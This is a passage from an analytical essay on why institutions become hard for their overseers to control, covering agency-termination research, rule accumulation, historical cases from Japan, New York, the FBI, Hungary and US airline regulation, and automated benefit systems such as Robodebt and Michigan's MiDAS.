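There is also no common scale for comparing what legislators want with what agencies do. Agencies do work as different as collecting taxes, approving vaccines and maintaining nuclear weapons, and legislators may disagree about whether a decision on pollution limits, for example, was a success or a failure. Improper payments avoid this problem because nearly everyone wants fewer of them. But this means the best measurement of oversight comes from a subject on which politicians agree, while theories of drift mostly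 concern subjects on which they disagree. Feinstein's count of criticisms covers more subjects, but it doesn't measure how far an agency was from what Congress wanted, only whether someone complained.

### Do agencies outlive the wish to end them?

Politicians who cannot correct an agency may still be able to abolish it. Weber thought bureaucracies were very hard to destroy, and the political scientist Herbert Kaufman seemed to confirm this in 1976. He identified 175 organisations within the main US government departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973.

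Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached a very different result. He followed 426 federal agencies created since 1946 and found that 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended by 1997, although the article gives the figure as 62 percent.

| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies studied | 175 that existed in 1923 | 426 created between 1946 and 1997 |
| Ended | 27 by 1973 | 251 by the end of 1997 |
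| Share ended | 15% | 59% |
| Approximate rate per year | 0.3% | 3.8% |

The yearly rates, which account for how long each agency was observed, differ more than tenfold. Much of the gap comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman compared two dates, so he missed agencies that opened and closed between them, such as one that lasted from 1933 to 1946. He also left out independent agencies, which may be more fragile than those inside departments.

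Many of Kaufman's agencies had a further advantage, because they had already survived the years when termination is most likely. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that the risk of termination peaks about five years after an agency starts work.

Lewis also defined termination broadly, counting any agency that changed its name, location and functions together, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining functions. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* mentions the Council on Economic Policy, which was created in 1973 and became part of an Economic Policy Board a year later. But the definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If half of Lewis's terminations were only reorganisations,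 the rate would still be about 1.9 percent a year, nearly six times Kaufman's.

Politics greatly affected which agencies survived. An agency's risk of being ended in any given year was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it began. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both Congress and the White House at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

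The record of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, fits this last result. In 2025 DOGE tried to all but eliminate several small agencies, including AmeriCorps, which runs community service programmes and is established by law. DOGE put almost all of AmeriCorps' staff on leave and ordered almost half of its grants cancelled. Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure* judges that the attempt to eliminate the agencies failed.

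Politicians can end agencies, but they do not necessarily end the ones that work badly. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies, which deliver services for ministries, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. O'Leary (2015) found that political turnover did not significantly affect which British public bodies the government listed for abolition or merger in 2010. Both results can be right, because O'Leary studied one government's list, while James and colleagues followed agencies through several changes of minister.

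Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, warns that high agency turnover could leave a president with less control if the agencies that last longest are also the most insulated from the president. Suppose a government starts with 50 insulated agencies and 50 that the president can direct. If 1 percent of the insulated agencies and 4 percent of the others end each year, and nobody creates new ones, about 82 percent of the survivors will be insulated after 50 years. The *Slaughter* ruling reduced this risk by weakening one of the main forms of insulation.

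### Do rules breed rules?

An institution can also become hard to control because its rules multiply. Each new rule may create exceptions, disputes and loopholes that lead to more rules, and some theorists of bureaucracy expected this growth to continue without limit.

*Limits to Bureaucratic Growth* (Schulz, 1998) tested this idea with records of rule-making at a large US research university. The more rules the university had, the fewer new ones it produced. Schulz argues that existing rules cover problems that would otherwise prompt new ones. For example, when a benefits office first meets a claimant who rents out a spare room, it may need a rule about rental income. The same rule then covers later claimants with lodgers, so staff meet fewer situations that seem new.

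This is good evidence against an explosion of rules at that university, but the total can keep growing even as the rate of production falls. Suppose two universities each have 100 rules and add 20 in the first year. Each year, the first adds 25 rules minus a twentieth of its existing total, so its total levels off at 500. The second adds 2,000 divided by its existing total, so its yearly additions keep shrinking but never reach zero. After 50 years they have about 470 and 460 rules, and an observer could hardly tell them apart. After 200 years they have about 500 and 900.

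The number of new rules is also a poor guide to how often an institution revises its old ones. Osadchiy (2011), in *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, cites a study of a German bank that changed its 246 personnel rules about 655 times in 18 years, or roughly 36 times a year, so revision was routine. Revision was slower in UNESCO's World Heritage programme, where Osadchiy found that rule-makers from more varied cultures took longer to agree on changes.

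Studies of government rules mostly find growth. Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn (2012) reported that every Dutch and European body of rules in their sample had expanded drastically. European rules replaced Dutch laws only to a small extent, and they were associated with more of the detailed Dutch rules that rank below laws. *The Ecology of EU Competition Law* (2012), by the same researchers, found that competition rules had grown by more than outside pressures could explain, which suggests that some of the growth came from the rules themselves.

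Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach, Xavier Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues have studied the same problem across democracies, under the name "policy accumulation". They count each combination of a target and an instrument as one policy, so a limit on sulphur dioxide from power stations and a tax on the same emissions are two policies. Governments add policies much more often than they remove them, because voters ask for solutions to new problems and every existing policy has defenders. Each addition may be sensible, but the agencies that carry out the policies do not necessarily get more staff, and when they don't, officials have to decide which duties to neglect.

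In 2024, Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues compared this burden with administrative capacity in environmental and social policy across 21 wealthy democracies over more than 40 years. The gap between the two was smaller where policymakers shared responsibility for carrying out policy, and where those who carried it out could easily take their concerns to policymakers.

This may explain why Schulz found a slowdown that the studies of governments did not. A university has to apply the rules it writes, so its own staff have more work to do if it writes too many. A national parliament can pass a law that a local office must enforce, and may never learn that the office has stopped enforcing older ones. The explanation is plausible, but these studies can't test it because they differ in too many other ways. Schulz measured how fast one organisation wrote new rules, while the others mostly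 measured the total across whole countries or areas of law.

The counts also give equal weight to a ban on leaded petrol and a minor labelling requirement, although one may take far more work to enforce than the other. A country with twice as many policies does not necessarily have twice the burden, and some additions, such as a single form that replaces five procedures, make the work easier. The growth in the number of policies is well established, but how much of it makes governments harder to steer is much less clear.

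## Historical cases of institutions that were hard to steer

Counts of rules and hearings leave out most of what happens between an institution and its overseers. Historians can follow a single institution for years and find out who gave which orders, who ignored them and what happened next. This section compares five cases from Japan, the United States and Hungary on four points: who had the right to control the institution, which rule they could have changed, why they didn't, and how the case ended. Control failed for years in four of them, and in the fifth an agency's own chairman helped to dismantle the agency.

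### The Kwantung Army in Manchuria

In 1931 the Kwantung Army was a Japanese force of about 10,000 men in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Its job was to guard a small leased territory and a Japanese-owned railway. Two of its staff officers, Seishirō Itagaki and Kanji Ishiwara, wanted Japan to seize the whole region, but the cabinet in Tokyo preferred to negotiate with China.

On the night of 18 September, a lieutenant set off a small explosive charge beside the railway near Mukden (now Shenyang). The blast did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The Kwantung Army blamed Chinese soldiers, attacked their barracks and held the city by the next day. The cabinet met on 19 September and decided to stop the fighting from spreading. Two days later the commander of Japan's army in Korea sent troops into Manchuria without the emperor's permission, which the rules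 required. On 22 September the cabinet accepted that the troops had gone and agreed to pay for them.

Japan's constitution of 1889 gave the emperor supreme command of the army. By custom, the general staff advised him on operations without going through the cabinet, so the prime minister could not order a regiment to halt. Only the emperor could propose a constitutional amendment, but politicians did change lesser rules about the army. In 1912 the army brought down a government by withdrawing its minister, who had to be a serving general, and refusing to supply another. The next year a new cabinet opened the post to retired officers.

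Existing rules were enough to punish the plotters, though. Army law allowed a death sentence for a commander who started hostilities without cause. The cabinet could also have refused to pay for the troops from Korea.

Recent experience suggested that officers would not be severely punished for such acts. In 1928 Daisaku Kōmoto, a colonel in the Kwantung Army, had blown up the train of the warlord who ruled Manchuria, killing him. The prime minister promised the emperor that Kōmoto would be properly punished, but the army resisted, and Kōmoto only lost his command. The prime minister resigned. In October 1931 a group of officers planned a coup in Tokyo, and their superiors confined the leaders for a few weeks at most. Ministers also had reason to fear for their lives. An assassin had shot one prime minister in 1930, and naval officers would kill another in May 1932.

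Rumours of a plot had already reached the government in Tokyo, and the army had sent a general, Yoshitsugu Tatekawa, to restrain the officers. Tatekawa, who seems to have sympathised with the plan, arrived in Mukden on 18 September, let his hosts take him to a restaurant, and had not delivered his message when the shooting started.

The cabinet resigned in December 1931, and by March 1932 Manchuria had become a puppet state. The Kwantung Army's commander later became the emperor's chief military aide, and Itagaki became army minister. This ended only in 1945, when Soviet troops overran Manchuria and Japan surrendered. Under American occupation, Japan's parliament used the old constitution's amendment rule to adopt the constitution of 1947, which requires every minister to be a civilian.

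Historians disagree about whether Tokyo's leaders were unable or unwilling to stop the army. Sadako Ogata, in *Defiance in Manchuria* (1964), showed how field officers forced their superiors and the cabinet to act. James Crowley replied in *Japan's Quest for Autonomy* (1966) that senior leaders mostly shared the officers' aim of strengthening Japan's position in Manchuria and made policy deliberately. Herbert Bix's biography of Emperor Hirohito (2000) puts more of the responsibility on the emperor, who could have demanded punishment but instead told the army to be more careful in future.

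One episode is strong evidence that Tokyo had some control over the army. In late November 1931 the Kwantung Army advanced towards the city of Jinzhou, but it turned back when the chief of the general staff used the emperor's authority to order its withdrawal. It took the city in January, after a more sympathetic cabinet had come to power. Hirohito also insisted on suppressing the rebel officers who occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, and their revolt collapsed within four days.

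Still, "unwilling" is too simple a description of a minister who expects to be assassinated if he orders the army to stop. The leaders could probably have stopped the conquest in its first days, but at great personal risk and for a policy that many of them only half believed in. Each success then increased the risk, because the newspapers and the public were delighted with the army.

### Robert Moses and the Triborough Authority

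A public authority is a body that a state creates to build something, such as a bridge. It borrows money by selling bonds and repays it from tolls. New York created the Triborough Bridge Authority in 1933 and expected it to close once the tolls had paid for its bridge. Robert Moses, who never won elected office, ran it from 1934 to 1968.

The mayor of New York City appointed the members of the Triborough Bridge Authority, and the state legislature set its powers by law. Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974), explains how Moses, who ran the Authority, escaped the control of both. In the late 1930s he drafted amendments that let the Authority sell new bonds before it had repaid the old ones and spend the money on new projects. By Caro's account, few of the legislators who voted for the amendments understood their effect. The Authority could stay in business as long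 as it had bonds to repay, so it could now extend its life by selling more. Forty-year bonds sold in 1955, for example, would let it continue until 1995.

Moses also wrote the Authority's powers into its contracts with bondholders. The US Constitution forbids states to pass any law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", so the legislature could not simply take those powers back while anyone still held the bonds. Selling bonds therefore entrenched the powers without a special majority. The tolls also gave Moses an income that no mayor or governor voted on, so politicians could not use the yearly budget against him as they do against ordinary agencies.

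The federal government could still stop Moses, because he needed its consent and had no contract with it. In 1939 he wanted to build a huge bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan. The War Department refused permission, saying that the bridge could trap ships in the navy yard if it were bombed. Moses blamed President Franklin Roosevelt, an old enemy. Whatever the real reason, the city got a tunnel instead.

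His other offices were easier to lose. He had often got his way by threatening to resign, but when he tried this with Governor Nelson Rockefeller in 1962, Rockefeller accepted his resignation, leaving him with Triborough. Rockefeller wanted its toll money for the subways and commuter railways, and in 1967 the legislature voted to put it under a new transport authority. The bondholders could have challenged this in court, but their trustee, the Chase Manhattan Bank, was run by the governor's brother David and agreed to the merger. Moses, who had expected a real job in the new organisation, didn't oppose it either. The merger took effect on 1 March 1968, and he became a consultant with little to do. Triborough still exists within the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, and in 2023 it collected more than $2.4 billion in tolls.

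A later case suggests that Moses was not bluffing about the legal barrier. In *United States Trust v. New Jersey* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by four votes to three, New Jersey's repeal of a promise to the bondholders of a neighbouring authority. But such contracts protect the bondholders' money, not the chairman's job, so a legislature willing to pay off the bondholders could have rewritten the law much sooner. For thirty years, no governor thought that gaining control was worth the expense.

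Moses was hard to control partly because politicians liked what he built. *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007), edited by Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson, argues that Caro attributed too much to Moses. Other American cities that had no one like him also drove motorways through poor districts in those years, because federal money and the planning ideas of the time encouraged it. If that is right, mayors and governors often tolerated his independence because he gave them bridges and took the blame for the evictions.

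### The FBI's domestic intelligence programmes

J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) from 1924 until his death in 1972. Between 1956 and 1971, the FBI ran secret operations called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", which went well beyond investigating crimes. Agents tried to break up political groups by spreading rumours, writing anonymous letters to spouses and getting people fired. They first targeted the Communist Party, and later the Ku Klux Klan, black political organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. a tape recorded with hidden microphones and an anonymous letter, which he read as an invitation to kill himself.

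The attorney general was Hoover's superior and could have forbidden the FBI's political intelligence work with a memo. No statute described what political intelligence the bureau could collect, and it relied on vague instructions that Roosevelt had given in the 1930s. Congress voted on the bureau's budget every year but rarely asked for details.

The FBI's overseers knew too little to object. Its "Do Not File" procedure kept records of illegal break-ins out of the central index, so even an honest search of the files would have missed them. Many politicians also suspected that Hoover had a file on them, which discouraged them from asking questions.

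Activists ended COINTELPRO's secrecy by breaking into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, on 8 March 1971 and mailing the files they found to newspapers and members of Congress. Hoover shut the program down within weeks. One of the stolen pages carried its code name, and a television reporter, Carl Stern, sued to find out what the name meant. He got the first documents in December 1973. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church with the power to demand files and question officials under oath, much as Weber had recommended for the German parliament. The committee found that field offices had proposed 3,247 COINTELPRO actions and that headquarters had approved 2,370 of them, or 73 percent.

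In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that tied domestic security investigations to evidence of violence or crime. Congress limited future FBI directors to ten years in office and created permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 it required court orders for wiretaps in national security cases. The number of open domestic security investigations fell from about 21,000 in 1973 to 626 in September 1976. It was already below 5,000 when the guidelines came into force, so they didn't cause most of the decline. Much of it apparently resulted from the earlier exposure of the FBI's activities.

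The FBI did keep secrets from its superiors, but the Church Committee did not accept that they were simply victims of deception. In 1958 Hoover had told Eisenhower's cabinet about the operations against the Communist Party, and later attorneys general received partial accounts of some other operations. Robert Kennedy personally approved wiretaps on King in 1963. The committee criticised presidents and attorneys general for failing to ask what the FBI was doing, and sometimes for asking it to spy on their own opponents. The secrecy suited some of them, because a superior who doesn't ask gets the benefit of the work and can honestly deny knowing about it.

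Levi's guidelines were also easy to loosen, and later attorneys general did so in 1983, 2002 and 2008. Congress considered a law defining the FBI's domestic intelligence powers but never passed one. The requirement to get a court order for wiretaps is in a statute, so changing it has taken an act of Congress.

### Hungary after 2010

In Hungary, the people with the power to amend the constitution escaped control. Parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can change the constitution. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority. According to BTI (2026), a German foundation's country report, Fidesz benefited from wide discontent with the previous government and with how Hungarian democracy was working.

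As an extra safeguard, Hungary's old constitution required four-fifths of the members of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new one. Fidesz escaped this rule in two steps. It deleted the clause with its two-thirds majority, then passed a new constitution in 2011 on its own votes.

*Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) describes how Fidesz built a system that protected the party. Fidesz gave loyalists terms of six, nine or twelve years in offices such as the Constitutional Court and the media regulator, so that they would stay in office after the party lost an election. It also extended the range of "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change. A 2013 amendment barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments.

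Hungary's budget rules were a less obvious obstacle to a new government. Parliament had to pass a budget by 31 March each year, with the consent of a three-member council. If parliament missed the deadline, the president could dissolve it. Two council members could therefore block a new government's budget and allow the president to force a new election. In spring 2026 all three members were Fidesz appointees, with terms running to 2029, 2031 and 2034.

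Voters had the right to replace the government every four years, but the electoral system gave the largest party a big bonus, as figures in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) show.

| Election | Party or coalition | Share of votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2022 | Main opposition coalition | 37% | 28% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 70% |
| 2026 | Fidesz | 38% | 26% |

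The bonus kept Fidesz in power with enough seats to rewrite any rule, but in April 2026 it benefited Péter Magyar's Tisza party. According to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026), Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, more than the 133 needed for a two-thirds majority.

On 13 July Hungary's parliament passed a sweeping constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz and its ally boycotting the vote, according to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). Scheppele, writing soon after the election, had been too pessimistic in expecting the most important reforms to be "stalled at best". President Tamás Sulyok and the Constitutional Court both owed their positions to Fidesz, and in Poland similar holdovers had left a reforming government with only modest gains after three years.

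OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), a commentary from a research institute in Warsaw, lists the constraints that Hungary has removed. The budget council has lost its veto. Fiscal policy, public finances and the management of state assets no longer require cardinal laws. The Constitutional Court can again review budget and tax laws in full, and its judges elect their own president. A retirement age of 70 removed four of the 15 judges, including the court's president, a founding member of Fidesz. An earlier amendment limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which prevents Orbán from returning to the post.

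Parliament also ended Sulyok's term early, and in August it elected András Baka to succeed him. Baka had lost his post as head of the Supreme Court under Orbán in 2011. After his election, he said that "one party captured the state" under Orbán, according to The Irish Times' *Hungarian parliament elects former supreme court head as president* (2026).

Orbán's defences failed because they all depended on a constitution that two-thirds of parliament could amend. Fidesz had built them to stop a successor with an ordinary majority. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have been in roughly the position Scheppele described, facing the budget trap every March. It won the extra seats largely because of an electoral system that Fidesz had designed to benefit itself. So the Hungarian case is weak evidence that lawful capture corrects itself.

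Magyar's methods have worried people who wanted Orbán gone. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) pointed out before the July vote that the public had five days to comment on the amendment, and that the government could have tried to impeach Sulyok under the existing rules. The retirement age also resembles a 2011 measure, when Fidesz forced out senior judges by lowering their retirement age to 62. The EU's highest court found that measure unlawful. A 12-year limit on serving in parliament, which counts past terms, will bar many current Fidesz members from standing again.

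Fidesz has given a delegation from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, a legal analysis describing the amendment as a breach of European standards, according to *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten* (Ancsy, 2026). *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026) reports that Sulyok asked for the Commission's view almost half a year ago and that it is due to adopt an opinion on 11 or 12 December. McCarthy (2026), writing from the American right in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, objects that Magyar has no mandate to weaken barriers that helped defend Hungary's sovereignty against the EU.

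The electoral system is still in place, but the government plans to change it and also wants a new constitution. A bill on how to write the constitution is open for public comment until 15 January (Molnár, 2026, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*). It would set up a 40-member body that includes the opposition, universities and civil organisations. That is more consultation than Fidesz offered, but a political scientist quoted in *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) warns that the body will have no power to decide and the government will write the final text.

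Tisza could make the next capture harder by requiring future amendments to have more than one party's consent, or a second vote after an election, though either rule would also limit Tisza. Scheppele cites research finding that 90 percent of the democracies that recovered from this kind of capture in the last thirty years had another autocratic episode within five years. That figure depends on what researchers count as an episode, and few of those recoveries began with a majority as large as Magyar's.

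### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. In forty years it let in no new major airlines. The president appointed its five members and Congress had written its statute, so both were well placed to change this, but for decades they had little reason to try. The established airlines liked being protected from competition, and passengers had no obvious way to tell they were overpaying.

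They found out because the Board had no authority over flights within a single state. In the mid-1970s a ticket from San Francisco to Los Angeles cost about $19, while one from Boston to Washington, a slightly longer trip, cost about $42. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised such comparisons at hearings in 1975. They showed what the same service cost without the agency, and overseers rarely get evidence this good.

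President Ford's chairman, John Robson, began to relax the Civil Aeronautics Board's policies. In 1977 President Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist who was openly sceptical of the Board's work. Kahn used the wide discretion in the old statute to approve discount fares and open routes to more airlines, without waiting for Congress. Most airlines opposed deregulation at first. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) describes how the Board's own actions weakened this resistance. Once Kahn was deregulating anyway, some airlines preferred a law with a fixed timetable to waiting to see what he would do next.

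Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The act scheduled the Civil Aeronautics Board to lose its power over domestic routes in 1981 and over fares in 1983, and to close at the end of 1984. The Board closed on schedule, but the Department of Transportation took over its remaining duties, such as subsidies for flights to small towns, so under a strict definition this might count as only a partial closure.

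Niskanen's budget-maximising official would never have done what Kahn did. But Kahn had a career to go back to, like the printers who could return to the composing room, and Carter had chosen him for his views. Two presidents from different parties and a leading Senate Democrat wanted much the same thing, so the Board could not exploit disagreement among its overseers. The fixed closing date also helped, because after 1978 the Board's defenders had to get a new law through Congress to save it, whereas before they had only needed to block one.

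People still argue about whether deregulation was good for passengers. Fares fell, but many airlines failed or merged. Either way, elected politicians decided to end an agency's work, and the agency stopped.

### The five cases compared

| Institution | Who was entitled to control it | Rule they could have changed | Why they didn't | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwantung Army | The emperor, and the cabinet through money | The army's separate chain of command | Fear, and sympathy with its aims | Tokyo accepted the conquest; defeat in 1945 |
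| Triborough Authority | Mayor, governor and state legislature | The Authority's statute | Bond contracts, and Moses's usefulness | Merger in 1968 |
| FBI | Attorney general, president and Congress | Limits on domestic intelligence | Secrecy, and reluctance to ask | Burglary, Senate inquiry and new rules |
| Hungary's government | Voters, through parliament | The constitution and election law | The party with the votes benefited | Landslide in 2026; reversal under way |
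| Civil Aeronautics Board | President and Congress | The 1938 statute | They did change it, after decades of little interest | Abolished at the end of 1984 |

Procedures for changing the rules existed throughout all four failures, though in Japan only the emperor could start the most important one. These procedures were most useful when somebody new had both the information and the votes to use them, as in Washington in 1976 and Budapest in 2026.

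Routine oversight did not end any of the four cases. They were ended by a lost war, a governor whose brother ran the relevant bank, a burglary and a landslide. But these cases may understate how often ordinary hearings, audits and budgets work, because programs that are stopped early rarely become well known. Hardly anyone would have heard of COINTELPRO if an ordinary hearing had stopped it in 1957.

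### Why such cases mislead about frequency

Historical cases are good evidence of mechanisms, because historians can check the order of events and who knew what. The order to withdraw from Jinzhou is a single event, but it rules out the claim that Tokyo had lost all control. A case can also refute a general rule. The case of the Civil Aeronautics Board shows that the head of an agency will not always fight for its survival.

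These cases do not show how often institutions escape control, because historians do not pick their subjects at random. In 2018 New York had 47 state authorities and 531 local ones. Moses's authorities became the subject of a biography of more than a thousand pages, while an authority that built its car park, repaid its bonds and did what the mayor asked rarely gets even a local newspaper article.

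Suppose that 20 of 1,000 institutions escape control, and that historians write books on 10 of those 20 but on only 10 of the other 980. Readers of these books may conclude that half of all institutions escape control, when only 2 percent do.

The same problem affects conclusions about causes. Long terms of office helped Fidesz loyalists keep their posts, but central bankers and judges in many well-run democracies have long terms too. Nearly every government agency also keeps secrets. To find out whether secrecy or long terms make a loss of control more likely, researchers would need to know how common they are among institutions that stayed under control, but historians rarely write about those institutions.

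Some failures are also missing from the record, because historians cannot distinguish an institution that has successfully hidden its misconduct from one that has none to hide. COINTELPRO might have stayed secret for many more years if the burglars in Pennsylvania had been unable to break into the FBI office.

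## Automated decision systems that were hard to stop

COINTELPRO stayed secret for years partly because its victims did not know who had written the letters or spread the rumours. An automated benefits system is harder to hide because the people it harms get letters from the agency that runs it. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands each ran a system that led them to demand money from thousands of people who did not owe it. Inquiries, audits and courts later established much of what officials knew and when, so these cases can help show whether officials had lost control of the software or just didn't use the control they had.

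### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, that used software to look for people the department had overpaid. Their benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The software took the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread them evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had declared, the department asked for an explanation. If the person didn't reply or couldn't produce payslips that might be five years old, the department treated the average as their actual income.

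Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 in total, and then loses her job. In each of the other 13 fortnights, she claims a benefit of $550 and correctly reports no earnings. Under a simplified version of the real rules, each dollar a claimant earns above $150 a fortnight reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

| | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
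| Benefit due per fortnight | $550 | $125 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $425 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

She owes nothing, but the department asks for $5,525 and can add a 10 percent penalty. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have irregular earnings. Austaxpolicy points out that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, because the tax year does not coincide with the academic year.

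For years the department had compared its records with the tax office's, and staff had checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting employers if necessary. After September 2016 the new system sent 20,000 letters a week. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Its own trials had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact at all. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this.

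The first legal warning came before the scheme began. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing in February 2015 that the plan would need a new law. The version of the plan that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary.

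By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and the department paused the online system to fix some of its faults. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal. Social Services produced a new in-house opinion that supported averaging and explained away the old one. The Ombudsman's report in April did not challenge the scheme's legality. The system resumed, and ministers cited the report whenever anyone criticised the scheme.

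The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

Meanwhile, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals were ruling that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected the debts in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed, but a ruling from a higher level might have bound it. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so the next claimant was unlikely to hear of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was not permissible, but the departments never had the draft advice finalised.

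The department used a similar approach when a claimant took it to the Federal Court in 2019. It recalculated her debt as zero, so she had no reason to continue the case. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion, and in September he advised that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November, shortly before formally settling her case, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

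Outsiders still knew little about what officials had known. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of about A$112 million and wrote that the flaw should have been obvious. But he saw little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" a more likely explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants used this evidence to add an allegation of deliberate or reckless abuse of office, and in June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million.

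### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), it could also spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, which produced false findings of overpayment in the same way as Robodebt.

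MiDAS went further by deciding that claimants had been dishonest. When the records didn't match, it put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account, asking among other things whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. Many people had found work and no longer checked the account. If they didn't answer within about ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. The penalty could be four times the benefit, on top of repayment, so a person who had received $5,000 might owe $25,000.

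Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in less than two years. The state first reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent. In 2017 it turned to about 28,000 other cases, many of which had involved staff at some stage. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) puts the share reversed up to that May at 47.5 percent. Human involvement may have helped, but the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. A process that is wrong nearly half the time is also still terrible. Later experiments have tested how well people catch a computer's mistakes.

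The agency could have learned about the errors from appeals, since claimants won most of them. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit that found fraud findings were upheld in only 8 percent of appeals. But auditors found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so many of them missed the deadline to appeal.

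Claimants and the car workers' union sued in federal court in April 2015, and local journalists took up the story. The fully automatic findings ended that August. The agency said that employees would check the computer's findings from that autumn, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). It settled the federal case in 2017 by agreeing to wider reforms. The state resisted paying compensation, arguing that some claimants had sued too late and that they could not claim damages from it at all. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the second argument by four votes to three in July 2022, and the state settled for $20 million that autumn, seven years after the automatic findings ended.

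### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays a large part of many parents' childcare costs in advance and checks the details later. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model that learned from earlier cases and picked out applications for staff to examine. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

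Staff made the final decisions, but the authority read the law to mean that parents could lose the entire benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs. The courts upheld this reading. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the state pays €9,000, and the parents can prove they paid only €800 of their €1,000 share. If the benefit covered 90 percent of the proven costs of €9,800, they would have to repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would have to repay €9,000, 50 times as much.

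The repayment rule caused most of the financial damage, while the scoring model helped determine which families suffered it. The same rule would have ruined other families if the authority had chosen them at random. With proportionate repayments, the model's selection would still have been discriminatory, but a family would not have lost its home over a missing receipt.

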